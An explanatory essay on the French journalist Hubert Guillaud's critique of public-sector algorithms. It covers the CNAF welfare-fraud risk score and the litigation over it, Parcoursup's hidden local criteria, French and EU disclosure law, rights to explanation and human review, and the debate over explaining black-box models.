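# Hubert Guillaud on regulating algorithms and contesting automated decisions

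## Who Hubert Guillaud is and what the proposals respond to

Hubert Guillaud is a French journalist who writes about the computer systems that public bodies and companies use to calculate, rank and check people. He worked as an expert at the Fing, a French non-profit think tank on digital technology, and for years edited its online magazine, InternetActu. He now writes *Dans les algorithmes* ("Inside the algorithms"), a website of editorials and long book reviews. In 2025 the Paris publisher La Fabrique published his book *Les algorithmes contre la société* ("Algorithms against society"). He wants public bodies to publish the code and criteria of their systems. He also wants people to get explanations of decisions and a real chance to contest them, with associations helping to force these changes.

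Someone can support all of these demands without sharing his view of why administrations calculate people. But that view explains the form the demands take, and why he has had doubts about some of them himself.

Guillaud works largely by discussing other people's writing, so readers have to keep track of whose argument he is presenting. In October 2026, MIT Press published a book by the American researcher Ben Green, which Guillaud (2026) reviewed in *Pour un réalisme algorithmique*. The site estimates that the review takes 48 minutes to read. A month later, Guillaud (2026) published *L’IA pour faire des économies dans le secteur public ?*, a piece on AI and public spending. Its standfirst describes an AI arms race between the state and its citizens, with no guarantee that the state will win. That sentence comes from The Economist, but Guillaud puts it in quotation marks only later in the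 piece.

### Four terms

An algorithm is a series of steps that turns inputs into a result. ANAS, the French national association of social workers, compares it to a recipe and points out that a cook who follows a recipe step by step can still ruin the dinner. The overall mark in the baccalauréat, the exam at the end of French secondary school, is also calculated by an algorithm, which multiplies each mark by the coefficient for its subject, adds up the results and divides the total by the sum of the coefficients.

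A score is a number that an algorithm assigns to a person to predict their behaviour or rank them against others. The CNAF, France's national family benefits fund, scores the households that draw benefits through its local offices, the CAF. La Quadrature du Net, an association that defends fundamental rights in the digital environment, describes this score in *Family Branch of the French Welfare System* as a ranking of the "risk" that someone is receiving money they are not entitled to.

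An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person with little or no human judgement in the individual case. Housing benefit works more or less like this. The CAF's computers use the household's income to recalculate the entitlement every three months, then pay the new amount, and hardly anyone looks at the file.

In decision support, a person makes the final decision. On Parcoursup, the national platform for admission to higher education, the committees of many courses start from a ranking calculated by software and then decide the order of applicants themselves. The terms overlap, since the CAF score is also decision support when an inspector receives it and decides what to do about the household.

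Espace de droits, a website that three French organisations run for people dealing with the welfare administration, lists the calculation of benefits, automated checks and the targeting of certain profiles as now part of how ordinary files are handled. The Défenseur des droits, France's official rights ombudsman, also addressed the subject in *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), a report on users' rights when algorithms change both the services and the work of the staff.

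### The diagnosis

Put as a short argument, Guillaud's diagnosis runs like this:

1. Computer systems now sort people in numbers that no human staff could handle.
2. Administrations and companies deploy them mainly to save money and to control people.
3. Their errors fall hardest on those with the least power.
4. So technical repair, on its own, will not be enough.

Guillaud has said each of these things in his own voice, though much of the evidence comes from others, and the second needs trimming.

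In Souveraine Tech's *Tous les rouages du numérique, du sol au plafond* (2022), an interview from April of that year, Guillaud described digital systems as able to process volumes beyond human reach and adjust to them in real time. He was talking about businesses that live on a hundredth of a euro per customer, but he went on to apply the point to the CAF, which by his figure ran 32 million checks in 2020. A year earlier, in *Une politique numérique de gauche est-elle possible ?* ("Is a left-wing digital policy possible?"), he had explained the mechanism to Berthier (2021), the editor of a Belgian magazine. Moving a paper file into a database changes more than the medium, because an office can then sort the file against all the others, match it with another service's records and run calculations over it, and it becomes easy to forget that the file concerns a person.

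Cost comes up throughout the conversation with Berthier. France digitised the theory part of the driving test to make the licence cheaper. A banking app costs less than branches and advisers, and six automatic tills cost less than a cashier. Guillaud said that if one looks only at costs, the digital version always wins. On control, he compared benefit fraud, which he put at between 1 and 10 billion euros, with tax fraud, which he put at 100 billion or more. He said there had been more convictions for benefit fraud than for tax fraud since 2016. The charity Secours catholique estimated that about 30% of benefits went unclaimed, and Guillaud asked why the state does not build systems that help people claim what they are owed.

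It is a good question, and the figures do show a choice of target, but they are weaker evidence of motive. An agency that checks for overpayments may think it is just applying the law, and some checks will presumably find that a household is owed more. Guillaud also overstated the contrast when he said that France deploys systems against benefit fraud and none against tax evasion. The French tax administration has used data mining to select files for audit since 2014.

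In 2026, Guillaud relayed a point from The Economist that the savings may never materialize. The British government hopes to save billions by using AI in the public sector, but citizens are also using AI to deal with the administration and to ask more of it. Even if the savings never materialize, saving money remains the purpose of these systems, which is consistent with the second premise. But that premise does not easily support the broadest version of his claim, made to Souveraine Tech, that every cog of the digital world serves a more radical capitalism. No set of welfare statistics could establish a claim that broad, and the proposals do not need it.

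Guillaud's main example in 2021 of who bears the errors came from the Netherlands, where the authorities had wrongly accused some 26,000 families of benefit fraud. He used the case to explain how a mistake spreads. Services exchange data, so an error in one file affects a decision in a second service, which affects a third, and the person at the end has no way of untangling it. His French example, in the Souveraine Tech interview, came from Changer de Cap, one of the organisations behind the rights website. A change in income of as little as 50 or 100 euros sets off an automatic check, and in three quarters of the cases observed the household temporarily lost all its benefits, including benefits that nobody was checking. That share is probably a poor guide to the average check, because people whose benefits have stopped are more likely to turn up among an association's cases than people whose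 check went smoothly.

Guillaud finds better support in the work of the sociologist Vincent Dubois, whose book *Contrôler les assistés* draws on twenty years of research on the French benefits system. In *Verify and punish*, a review of the book, Duvoux (2023) summarises its finding that more eligibility checks have meant greater severity towards people on low and insecure incomes. Better support also comes from the audit of the CNAF algorithm in *France's Digital Inquisition*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports with the newspaper Le Monde. The audit found evidence of both direct and indirect discrimination against groups that French law protects.

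The algorithm compares claimants with one another, so the audit's findings can't be explained just by the fact that a benefits office deals mostly with poor people. Flagging someone is not in itself an error, but an investigation harms an innocent household, and the reporters describe a dramatic toll on the lives of people whom the system had flagged. The third premise therefore holds, at least for welfare.

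Guillaud discussed the available remedies with Berthier and found them all inadequate. French law allows the police to use facial recognition only in cases of "absolute necessity", but the news site StreetPress had reported that officers used it more than a thousand times a day, mostly in routine identity checks. Technical limits on access are too easy to get round. Budget cuts tend to hit staff before equipment, and ethical assessments cannot easily account for effects they have no means of measuring, such as what widespread video surveillance does to civil liberties. He said that prohibition was the one remedy that had hardly been tried. A year later, he told Souveraine Tech more bluntly that as soon as someone proposes a technical solution, we should tell ourselves that it is a bad answer.

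The presumption against every technical answer follows partly from the premises. A CNAF fraud score that never made a mistake would still target claimants and do nothing for people who miss out on benefits. Better engineering does not change what a system is for, which I take to be the link between the second premise and the fourth. But a wrongly accused family gains from a lower error rate whatever the system's purpose, so the presumption goes too far.

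In Guillaud's account, Green's book takes a more patient approach. It argues that data scientists should move from measures of fairness to structural interventions, so that they keep working in their field but change its aims.

### From exemplary algorithms to refusal, and part of the way back

Guillaud started from a different position. In his InternetActu articles of 2017 and 2018, he looked for what would make a public algorithm responsible, or even exemplary, which assumes that the state could build a good one if it tried. The political theme was already present in his writing, however. In February 2018 he published an article, which ANAS cites, titled "L'austérité est un algorithme" ("Austerity is an algorithm").

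By 2021 the hope had mostly gone. Julia Laïnae and Nicolas Alep had written a book against what they call *alternumérisme*, the belief that a better digital world is possible if public authorities or non-commercial groups take charge of it. Guillaud quoted them at length to Berthier and agreed that this reformism had changed nothing. He also said that opening code and data would not put the technology back at the service of citizens, which is awkward for anyone who now asks for source code. He cared about what the calculations produce, whether the code is public or private.

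Yet the reforms Guillaud proposed in the same interview suggest that he had not given up on change. He wanted decisions to be explainable. He wanted the state to calculate entitlements such as housing benefit once a year, over whichever period favours the claimant, because people who depend on 150 or 200 euros a month for the rent need to know how much they will receive. He suggested fixing the number of counter staff that a population needs, as is done for doctors. He also thought that police and social services should have no access to children's school records, and that some areas of life should be kept free of computers altogether, though he admitted it was hard to say which.

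In a 2022 interview with Souveraine Tech, Guillaud also said he would like "a kind of law" to reverse the burden of proof for technology companies. Drug companies have to show that a product is safe before they sell it, whereas citizens have to prove that a technology is harmful after its release, by which time the firms have moved on.

The book followed in 2025, and its title sets algorithms against society. His more recent writing is less stark than that title. In September 2026 he reviewed an essay by Irénée Régnauld, also published by La Fabrique. The review, *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech* ("Getting past tech's binaries"), praises the essay for rejecting the simplifications of both technology's enemies and its apostles (Guillaud, 2026). Régnauld does not think digital technology inevitably leads to authoritarianism. He blames habits the French state already had, including keeping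 administrative files on people, expanding police powers and pursuing the poor.

This is hard to reconcile with Guillaud's 2021 description of digital technology as porous "by nature". If the problem is inherent to the technology, refusing it is the sensible response. But law and outside pressure can change what the state does with the technology, so demands for disclosure and contestation make much more sense if the problem lies there. Guillaud's friendly review doesn't amount to a change of mind, but it suggests that he now leans towards blaming the state's use of the technology.

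### The reply: people behind counters are arbitrary too

Guillaud seldom compares automated administration with the older kind, though the comparison is an obvious one. A clerk with discretion can be kind, but can also be tired, prejudiced or badly informed. Two families in the same situation may get different answers in different towns, and the one that knows how to argue may do better. A fixed rule in a computer gives both families the same answer, and an auditor can later test it on thousands of cases, which nobody can do with a clerk's mood. Some administrations have adopted automatic procedures to limit the effect of social workers' prejudices.

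The argument has current defenders in France. Puel (2026) argues in the review Le Grand Continent that the country needs a bureaucratic revolution and that AI could make one possible (*La France a besoin d’une révolution bureaucratique. L’IA pourrait la rendre possible*). According to the article's standfirst, people who fear Orwell too much end up resigned to Kafka.

Guillaud comes closest to an answer in the Berthier interview. He said that automation, as administrations practise it, does not deliver the neutrality and impartiality people expect, because its first purpose is to reduce the number of beneficiaries. He added that the calculations often use wrong or incomplete information, and that those who run them are too often indifferent to the harm that miscalculations do to people.

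This answer is incomplete. It concerns only automation "as practised", so a fixed rule with a generous purpose might still be fairer than a clerk. Guillaud seems to accept this when he asks for benefits to be paid automatically. The answer also doesn't show that the clerks were better. Dubois's history traces the severity of checks to politics and institutions as well as to tools, which gives some reason to think that a government determined to cut the number of people on benefits would find a way to do it with paper records.

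But the reply has a large gap, because it is a defence of rules and a risk score is not a rule in the relevant sense. The housing benefit formula treats households with the same income, rent and family alike. A risk score can lead to an inspection of only one of two households that have both declared everything correctly, because that household shares more characteristics with past cases of overpayment. Equal treatment under a rule also depends on people being able to find out what the rule is. When Guillaud spoke to Souveraine Tech in 2022, the CAF was not telling recipients their scores or how it calculated them.

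## Public disclosure of code and criteria, and the associations that obtain it

Guillaud had been asking how such systems worked for at least five years when he complained in 2022 about the CAF's secrecy. At the Fing, Guillaud and Marcou (2017), in *Nos systèmes*, proposed a "social reverse engineering" of technical systems, with support from the government's modernisation office. Reverse-engineering a machine means working out how it functions without having the plans. Their list of systems included scoring, pricing software and online platforms as well as machine learning, and they warned against letting attention to AI obscure the other systems. The demand to know how systems work therefore covers the housing benefit formula as much as any AI.

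A public body can disclose one thing about a system without disclosing the rest. The CNAF, for example, can announce that its score exists. It can publish the source code its programmers wrote. It can publish the criteria and weightings, which are the facts about a household that count and how much each one counts. It can publish measured effects, such as how often the score flags single mothers compared with their share of all claimants. It can also explain its policy choice to use a score to look for overpayments when it could look for unclaimed benefits instead.

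These distinctions help to reconcile Guillaud's demand for code with his doubts in 2021 about opening it. The two positions are consistent if code is mainly a way to learn the criteria and the effects, which are the subject of most of his questions about the CAF.

### Parcoursup: open code, hidden criteria

Until 2017 the Admission Post-Bac platform allocated places in higher education. The education ministry had never explained how the platform's algorithm worked, according to the law firm Alain Bensoussan Avocats (2018), and the national audit court complained that no legal text set out the system's purpose or rules. OpenDataFrance's *Autres sources* lists a July 2017 article by Guillaud about the platform. In the title, he asked whether it was a textbook case of a public algorithm.

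Parcoursup replaced the earlier platform in 2018, and the government put the central code online that May. According to L'Opinion's *Parcoursup, désincarnation et bataille juridique* (2022), ministers said that anyone could now check that Parcoursup followed the law. The central code does contain real choices, such as what to do when a course is about to miss both its quota for scholarship holders and its quota for local applicants. The computer scientist Claire Mathieu explained in a slide presentation that the algorithm then moves up a local scholarship holder if there is one, failing that any scholarship holder, and failing that a local applicant without a scholarship. Mathieu (2022) sums up the relationship between law and code as the law making the code.

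But the central algorithm starts from rankings that the courses supply. An applicant's rank depends on how a committee weighs mathematics marks, French marks and teachers' comments, and many committees apply these weightings through "local algorithms". By August 2022, unions of pupils, students, teachers and parents had spent four years in court over these algorithms.

One member of parliament told the Assemblée nationale that even the published code was unusable because the ministry had not released the data model's documentation, and wondered whether the whole exercise was public relations. When another member asked for the local algorithms, the ministry pointed to the central code. A later answer to the Assemblée stated that the processing "carried out by Parcoursup" with an effect on admissions was already public. That is true only because universities and schools, not Parcoursup, run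 the local calculations.

In April 2020, the Conseil constitutionnel, which rules on whether French laws respect the constitution, required each institution to publish its criteria after the admissions round and to state how far it had used algorithms. Applicants still can't reconstruct the ranking if they have the criteria but not the weightings.

### The law since 2016, and who obeys it

Parcoursup's central code is public under a special law of 2018. The general rules come from the Digital Republic law of 7 October 2016, which made source code an administrative document that anyone may request. It also told public bodies with at least 50 staff to publish online the rules of the main algorithms behind their decisions about individuals. Separately, it gave individuals a right to know when an algorithm had contributed to a decision about them and to ask for its rules. (The EU AI Act adds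 registration duties for some systems.)

The exceptions to disclosure are wide. An authority can withhold business secrets, private information, and material whose release would endanger national defence, public security, the security of computer systems or the prevention of offences. The 2016 law also does not require an authority to measure whom its system selects or to justify having the system. *Les algorithmes publics*, the government's guide on data.gouv.fr, treats publishing code as only one way for an authority to be accountable, alongside describing, justifying and explaining the system.

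Compliance was poor from the start. *Ethique et responsabilité des algorithmes publics* (2019), a report from ENA, the national school for senior civil servants, concluded that administrations had yet to absorb the new rules. The best evidence since then is *L’ineffectivité du droit d’accès à l’information sur les algorithmes* (2025), by Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, lawyers and computer scientists at a university near Paris. In 2023 their group picked fourteen algorithms, from the one in a metro turnstile to the one that estimates tax fraud risk, and asked the public and private bodies responsible for them for information. Six gave a substantive answer, and five of those refused. The sixth, the employment agency then called Pôle emploi, sent the code that determines which jobseekers' emails its staff should read first.

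The group then searched court rulings and found only two relevant judgments on access to source code between June 2022 and August 2024. Anyone refused a document must go to the CADA, the commission on access to administrative documents, before going to court, so the researchers also wanted to study the commission's opinions. The CADA could not supply a full set because it had no adequate means of anonymising them. One of the researchers referred the matter to the CADA itself, which set a one-year deadline to comply and missed it.

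They had more material on the individual right. Litigants had raised it in 163 rulings and won on it once, in December 2022, when a court in Cergy-Pontoise annulled a demand to repay housing benefit because the letter had not mentioned the algorithm. In the other rulings, judges almost always reasoned that the algorithm had only chosen whom to check and that an official had made the decision.

This high failure rate is a poor measure of how often authorities refuse to disclose, because nearly all of these claimants wanted to cancel a debt and used the missing notice as one argument among several. The same lawyer, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, represented the claimant in 90% of the cases. Few people use the law, and its use can depend heavily on one person's interest in it.

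The Observatoire des algorithmes publics (ODAP), an independent group, is compiling a catalogue of the algorithms French authorities use, the sort of list the law expected those authorities to publish themselves. Its co-founder Soizic Pénicaud, testifying under oath to the Assemblée nationale, distinguished software that has calculated taxes and benefits for sixty years from systems that match people with places or transplant organs, and from those that predict behaviour from past cases. The summary of her interview in Trench Tech's *France algorithmes publics hors la loi* states that the administration does not meet its legal duties.

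### How the CNAF score works

The CNAF score is of the type Pénicaud calls predictive. Each month the CNAF's software processes data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores, according to the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). Each score estimates how likely a check on the household is to find an overpayment. Local offices choose which files to check from lists of the highest-scoring ones, ranked by score. In 2021 high scores led to 254,158 checks, covering about 1.9% of claimant households.

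The version in use since January 2026 uses two years of data. It contains two formulas because the state began filling in claimants' income declarations for them in March 2025. One formula covers the months before that change and the other the months after, and the final score weights each by the time it covers. According to the ethics committee's minutes (Cnaf (2025)), both formulas will remain in use until March 2027.

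The weightings are odds ratios. If a household's probability of an overpayment is *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each characteristic multiplies those odds by a fixed number. An odds ratio of 1 changes nothing, and anything above 1 raises the score. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief from January 2026, lists the ratios that count against claimants. The example below applies the formula for the months since March 2025 to two invented couples. Both have declared everything correctly, and they are alike on every other variable.

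| | Couple A | Couple B | Odds ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average benefits per month | under €200 | €200 to €1,400 | 1.8 |
| *Prime d'activité*, a top-up for low earners | none | over €250 | 2.6 |
| The claimant's partner | in work | not working | 1.3 |

Multiplying the three ratios gives about 6.1. If couple A had a 2% risk, couple B's would be about 11%. If couple B also had a child over 19, which carries a ratio of 2.1, their risk would rise to about 21%. The brief lists the variables that raise a score because those are the ones the claimants object to, so a real household may have others that lower its score.

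A high ratio also doesn't show that these households cheat. The *prime d'activité* depends on earnings that can change from month to month, so people who receive it have more chances to make an honest mistake. That may be a reason to check them to recover overpayments, but it is also a reason to simplify the benefit.

La Quadrature du Net obtained much less than this, and only after taking its request for the code to the CADA, which gave its opinion in December 2022. In March 2023 the CNAF released parts of old versions but withheld the one in use. La Quadrature published what it received, and the list of variables and odds ratios for the 2010 and 2014 models later became an exhibit in court. The CNAF itself published the current code on 15 January 2026.

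### The case before the Conseil d'État

Fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature, Amnesty International France and ANAS, asked the CNAF's director to repeal the decision to use the score. He did not reply, and under French law his silence became a refusal on 16 September 2024. In October they asked the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to annul that refusal. ANAS has put the application online. According to a later brief on the ANAS site, their main ground was that the processing was out of proportion to its aim of combating overpayments.

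La Quadrature bases another claim on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be such a decision. La Quadrature argues that the same applies to the CNAF score. According to La Quadrature, the CNAF replies that calculating a score is not a decision and that inspectors never see the scores. La Quadrature answers that if the score strongly affects who gets checked, Article 22 applies, and if it does not, the CNAF has no need to process all that data.

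The dilemma is a good reply to the CNAF's point about inspectors, since they work from lists already sorted by score. It doesn't settle whether a check, which may end with no change to anyone's benefits, affects a person seriously enough. Changer de Cap collected cases of households losing all their benefits during a check, which are relevant to that question. The November 2025 minutes of the CNAF's ethics working group (Cnaf (2025)) record a "real risk" that a court would treat the score as an automated decision. Some of the claimant organisations sit on the CNAF's ethics committee, however, so this isn't necessarily the fund's own view.

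The main evidence on discrimination is an internal study that the CNAF's statisticians produced in October 2025. They compared the top 5% of scores with all claimants and found that single parents, especially single mothers, were overrepresented, as were unemployed people and people from outside the EU. The CNAF now disputes that its own study is reliable or significant. La Quadrature replies that the study covered every claimant in 2024, so sampling error cannot explain the result, and that nearly all of the 1.9% whom the CNAF checks will come from that top 5%. The CNAF also told the court that its targeting "tends, by construction" to fall more on low-income households than on better-off ones, though less on those with no income at all. La Quadrature treats this as an admission. The CNAF has at least admitted the effects, but the court would still have to decide whether a legitimate aim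 justifies them.

The organisations also allege direct discrimination, because family situation itself raises the score. The CNAF responds that it needs such facts to calculate benefits. La Quadrature convincingly answers that using the number of children to calculate a family's allowance does the family no harm, but using it to decide whom to investigate may.

Ten more organisations joined in January 2026. They include the trade unions CGT and Solidaires, a union of welfare and employment staff, Data for Good, and the European groups EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and Panoptykon. The Défenseur des droits had sent observations in October 2025 that, according to the claimants, confirmed the discrimination. In La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the group's legal officer, Bastien Le Querrec, called for a referral to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would count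 across Europe.

The CNAF published its code five days before filing a brief that still defended secrecy. Within two weeks La Quadrature had used the new weightings to add a fallback claim, asking the court to strike down the system from 1 January 2026 if it rejected the other claims. La Quadrature still lacked the weightings of the 2018 model, which was in force at the time of the refusal. But La Quadrature du Net (2026) dates its request for them to 28 January, the same day as its own brief, so the CNAF could not have been expected to reply by then. The organisations expected a hearing in the spring, but no judgment appears to have followed by early December 2026.

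### Why associations

Guillaud treats associations as investigators, for example by using Changer de Cap's case files. He seems to do this because of how errors spread between services. An association that collects a hundred files can see a pattern that a single claimant would miss. It can also pursue a lawsuit for years, which hardly anyone would do over a few hundred euros of housing benefit.

Associations also find things that no release of code would reveal. In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net (2026) began a new case against data sharing between the police and welfare offices, which does not depend on the score. By its account, the police can have someone's benefits checked on mere suspicion, and several thousand such checks happen each year. A former CAF inspector described colleagues ringing police contacts to ask what their files held on a claimant.

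Associations are a good check on official disclosure, but they can't adequately replace it. They choose their cases, and a system that harms people no association works with may escape notice. Funding can also be a problem. Guillaud told PAC, the Belgian organisation behind the magazine that interviewed him in 2021, that digital projects outside the commercial model stay minor and underfunded. Groups that investigate the state can face the same difficulty.

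### Fraudsters, trade secrets and refusal

The CNAF's long refusal to release its current code points to the most familiar objection to disclosure, that publishing the score teaches people how to avoid a check. This objection is weak for most of the variables. A family cannot change a 19-year-old's age, and if a partner takes a job to lower the score, the family's entitlement changes too.

Some variables do describe behaviour, and for these the objection to disclosure is stronger than its critics allow. A claimant who twice corrects the pre-filled income figure downwards, by €150 each time, is 2.9 times as likely to be targeted. A fraudster who reads this will stop at one correction, but so might an honest claimant whose pre-filled figure is wrong, and who now has to choose between losing money and raising the risk of an inspection.

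Random checks would limit the damage, because nobody can prepare for them. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposed them wherever there is no specific sign of fraud. The CNAF detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million, according to its *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026). The first year in which the working code is public is 2026. A sharp fall in detected fraud that year would support the objection, although the new model and the pre-filled forms will make the two years harder to compare.

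Trade secrets matter more when an authority buys a system than in the French cases, where public bodies run both the CNAF score and Parcoursup. A review in La Vie des idées (2018) of work by the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale presents business and state secrets as parts of one wider opacity, which technical complexity makes worse. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*, relays the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril's remark that nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that people can apply in their heads, which suggests one reason vendors prefer systems that are hard to interpret.

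A supplier can have a fair claim to protect its code, but a much weaker one to protect the criteria by which a public body treats citizens. Before signing the contract, the public body can insist on publishing those criteria and the measured effects. Some suppliers may then decline to bid, but that seems acceptable because the public body otherwise couldn't tell people what rule it applies to them.

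The strongest objection to transparency rules comes from Félix Tréguer, a researcher and member of La Quadrature du Net. He argues that they can make automation acceptable when people ought to refuse it. Once an authority has published its code and set up an ethics committee, people debate how to score the poor properly instead of whether to score them at all. Cnaf's press kit for the new model, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), could illustrate his point. It advertises a "more transparent" algorithm and promises to combine effective checks with ethics.

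Guillaud (2026) raises a similar worry about audits in *Auditer l’IA*, a review of an American book on the subject. He warns that auditing has become the main way of regulating AI and could become the only one, and that it could lose its effect with use. The day before, in *Pour une IA au service de l’intérêt public* (Guillaud, 2026), he had relayed a call by the American institute Data & Society for independent audits of chatbots.

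The benefits case is the best reply to Tréguer, because disclosure there supplied facts that refusal needs. La Quadrature welcomed the CNAF's publication, said that transparency alone was not enough, and continued to ask the court to ban the system, using the published weightings as new evidence. Parcoursup supports Tréguer, however, because ministers could point to the open central code whenever anyone asked about the local rankings. The cases differ partly in what each body disclosed and partly in whether anyone could use it to stop the system. Timing also matters, because refusal remains a practical choice if an authority publishes its criteria and expected effects before it starts using a system. The CNAF published its new model in the same month it began using it.

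## Explanations, human review and the means to contest a decision

Publishing the housing benefit formula does little to help a tenant whose own file contains a mistake. Suppose a former employer reported the same month's salary of €1,900 twice for a claimant named Nadia. The CAF's software adds up her income over twelve months, gets a total that is too high and refuses her housing benefit. Nadia can ask for an explanation, for a person to review the decision, and for the decision to be changed. These are separate rights, and she could get an explanation and a review and still be refused the benefit.

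### Being told why

A French benefits office must give reasons when it refuses a benefit that the law grants to everyone who qualifies. "Your income exceeds the limit" might meet that requirement, but it would tell Nadia almost nothing. Under the 2016 law, she can also ask for the algorithm's rules. The CAF must then tell her in intelligible form how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, what operations it performed, which data it used and where they came from. It must also give the parameters, and any weightings, as they applied to her. She most needs the origin of the data, because it leads her to the employer.

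Article 15 of the GDPR covers private companies too. Anyone subject to a fully automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer a poor risk. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Dun & Bradstreet might do better to explain how far different data would have changed the result. If it claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give the disputed material to the regulator or the court, which would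 weigh the two sides' interests.

An authority can therefore publish all its code and still owe each person an explanation. The court also said the purpose of this right is to let people contest the decision, so it seems fair to judge an explanation by how much it helps them appeal.

### Can anyone explain a black box?

Guillaud was asking for explainable decisions in 2021. In November 2026 Guillaud called explainability a contradictory notion, because it can mean helping developers improve a model or telling the people who use it why it reached a result. He was introducing an argument by Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who ran investigations at AlgorithmWatch until 2026 and now writes the newsletter Gargant'IA. Kayser-Bril in turn credits the American researcher Cynthia Rudin. The argument is a dilemma:

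1. The explanations of a black box are either always right or sometimes wrong.
2. If they are always right, the box is not black.
3. If they are sometimes wrong, nobody can trust them.
4. So nobody can keep a black box and also explain it in a way that people can trust.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, mainly attacked one technique, in which a second, simpler model imitates the black box. A perfect imitation could replace the original. If the imitation agrees with the original only 90% of the time, it is wrong about the original in one case out of ten.

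The second premise holds for an explanation of a whole model, but it is weaker for a single decision. A bank can run its black-box model again with $1,000 less debt and truthfully tell the applicant that the answer would have been yes, without examining how the model works. The Court of Justice suggested something similar. Rudin discusses this example and thinks such statements generally fall short for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that matters differs from person to person and partly because the applicant may have circumstances that the database does not contain. The bank also chooses which change to report, when a higher income or a longer job history might have changed the result too. Suppose the CAF tells Nadia that she would have qualified with €1,900 less income. That is true, but it suggests that she earned too much, when the actual cause was a duplicate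 entry.

The third premise is weaker than the 10% alone suggests. The office knows the black box's decision about Nadia, so it can check whether the imitation gives the same answer and discard the explanation if it doesn't. Rudin's more serious point is that an imitation can give the right answer for the wrong reasons. Her example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in American data, so an imitation could match the predictions quite well by using race. The explanation would then be that the model predicts someone's arrest because they are black, even though the model never used race. Comparing the answers would not reveal this error.

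Even so, an explanation that is only partly reliable can support an appeal, and it should be enough to open one. To complain, Nadia needs a lead that she can check against her payslips, not proof of what the software did. If the lead is good, she can prove her case with the payslips. A bad lead wastes her time, which matters when she has two months to appeal. But the CAF can't use an explanation that may be wrong to show that its refusal was right, so it should never reject an appeal on that basis. An approximate explanation probably also fails the Court of Justice's test, since a model that imitates the result using other variables does not describe the principles actually applied.

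The dilemma proves less than Kayser-Bril wants, but he is right to prefer a model that people can read directly. Rudin compares COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, with a one-sentence rule that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two were about equally accurate on data from Broward County in Florida. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

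Kayser-Bril says that lawmakers could require interpretable models, at least where they perform as well as black boxes. Guillaud reports this approvingly, and the idea goes back to a mandate that Rudin floated. It would be hard to enforce, because someone has to show that an equally good interpretable model exists, and a benefits office won't know if nobody has tried to build one. Rudin's milder alternative seems a better place to start. It would make organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. French law already goes some way in this direction. In 2018 the Conseil constitutionnel ruled that an administration may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's control and approval.

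But legibility has limits as a remedy. The Florida rule is clear, yet it treats an 18-year-old man differently from an 18-year-old woman with the same record. Anyone can now read the weightings in the CNAF score, but La Quadrature du Net still wants a court to ban it. Rudin's claim that simple models perform as well as complex ones is also strongest for structured data with meaningful variables, which includes income records but not letters from claimants.

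### The person who looks again

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards. French law allows administrations to automate many individual decisions, but it forbids them to decide an administrative appeal by automated processing alone, so a person would have to rule on any appeal Nadia makes.

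Under Article 22, people can demand human intervention only if no human took the decision, which gives organisations an incentive to try to escape the duty by having an employee approve each result. The *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 closed part of this loophole. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA gave the applicant the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the weightings secret and said that its clients took the decisions. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had to seek an explanation from the lender, which didn't have one, and SCHUFA, which did, would not have had to provide it.

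The ruling helps to establish when a person's involvement is too slight to count, but it doesn't ensure that reviewers do their job well. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, states in *Contrôle humain, décisions hybrides* (2024) that procedures combining people and algorithms work only if the person can assess the system's output with full knowledge of the facts.

Guillaud (2026), in *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, doubts that this condition is often met. Most of the article relays the legal scholar Antonio Aloisi, who was once put on standby at an airport because the airline's algorithm had overbooked his flight. Staff were there to help, but the two free seats went to the first two people on the list, regardless of anyone's circumstances. Aloisi concluded that the human in the loop only conveyed what the algorithm had decided.

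Aloisi distinguishes two purposes of human review, keeping somebody accountable and correcting bad decisions. An organisation can achieve a version of the first simply by naming a person. An auditor can confirm that the person exists much more easily than establish that a system does not discriminate. The reviewer is then left with problems that arose when others designed the system or chose to deploy it. The reviewer often lacks the information, training or authority to fix them, but takes the blame when the system fails. Guillaud comments that the human is supposed to save the machine without any means of doing so.

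The airline story is a vivid but imperfect example. The clerk could not have created a third seat, however much authority they had. More discretion might have helped a passenger on the way to a funeral, or just the one who complained most forcefully. EU law serves these passengers better by giving them a right to fixed compensation when an airline denies them boarding against their will, regardless of what the person at the gate is able or willing to do.

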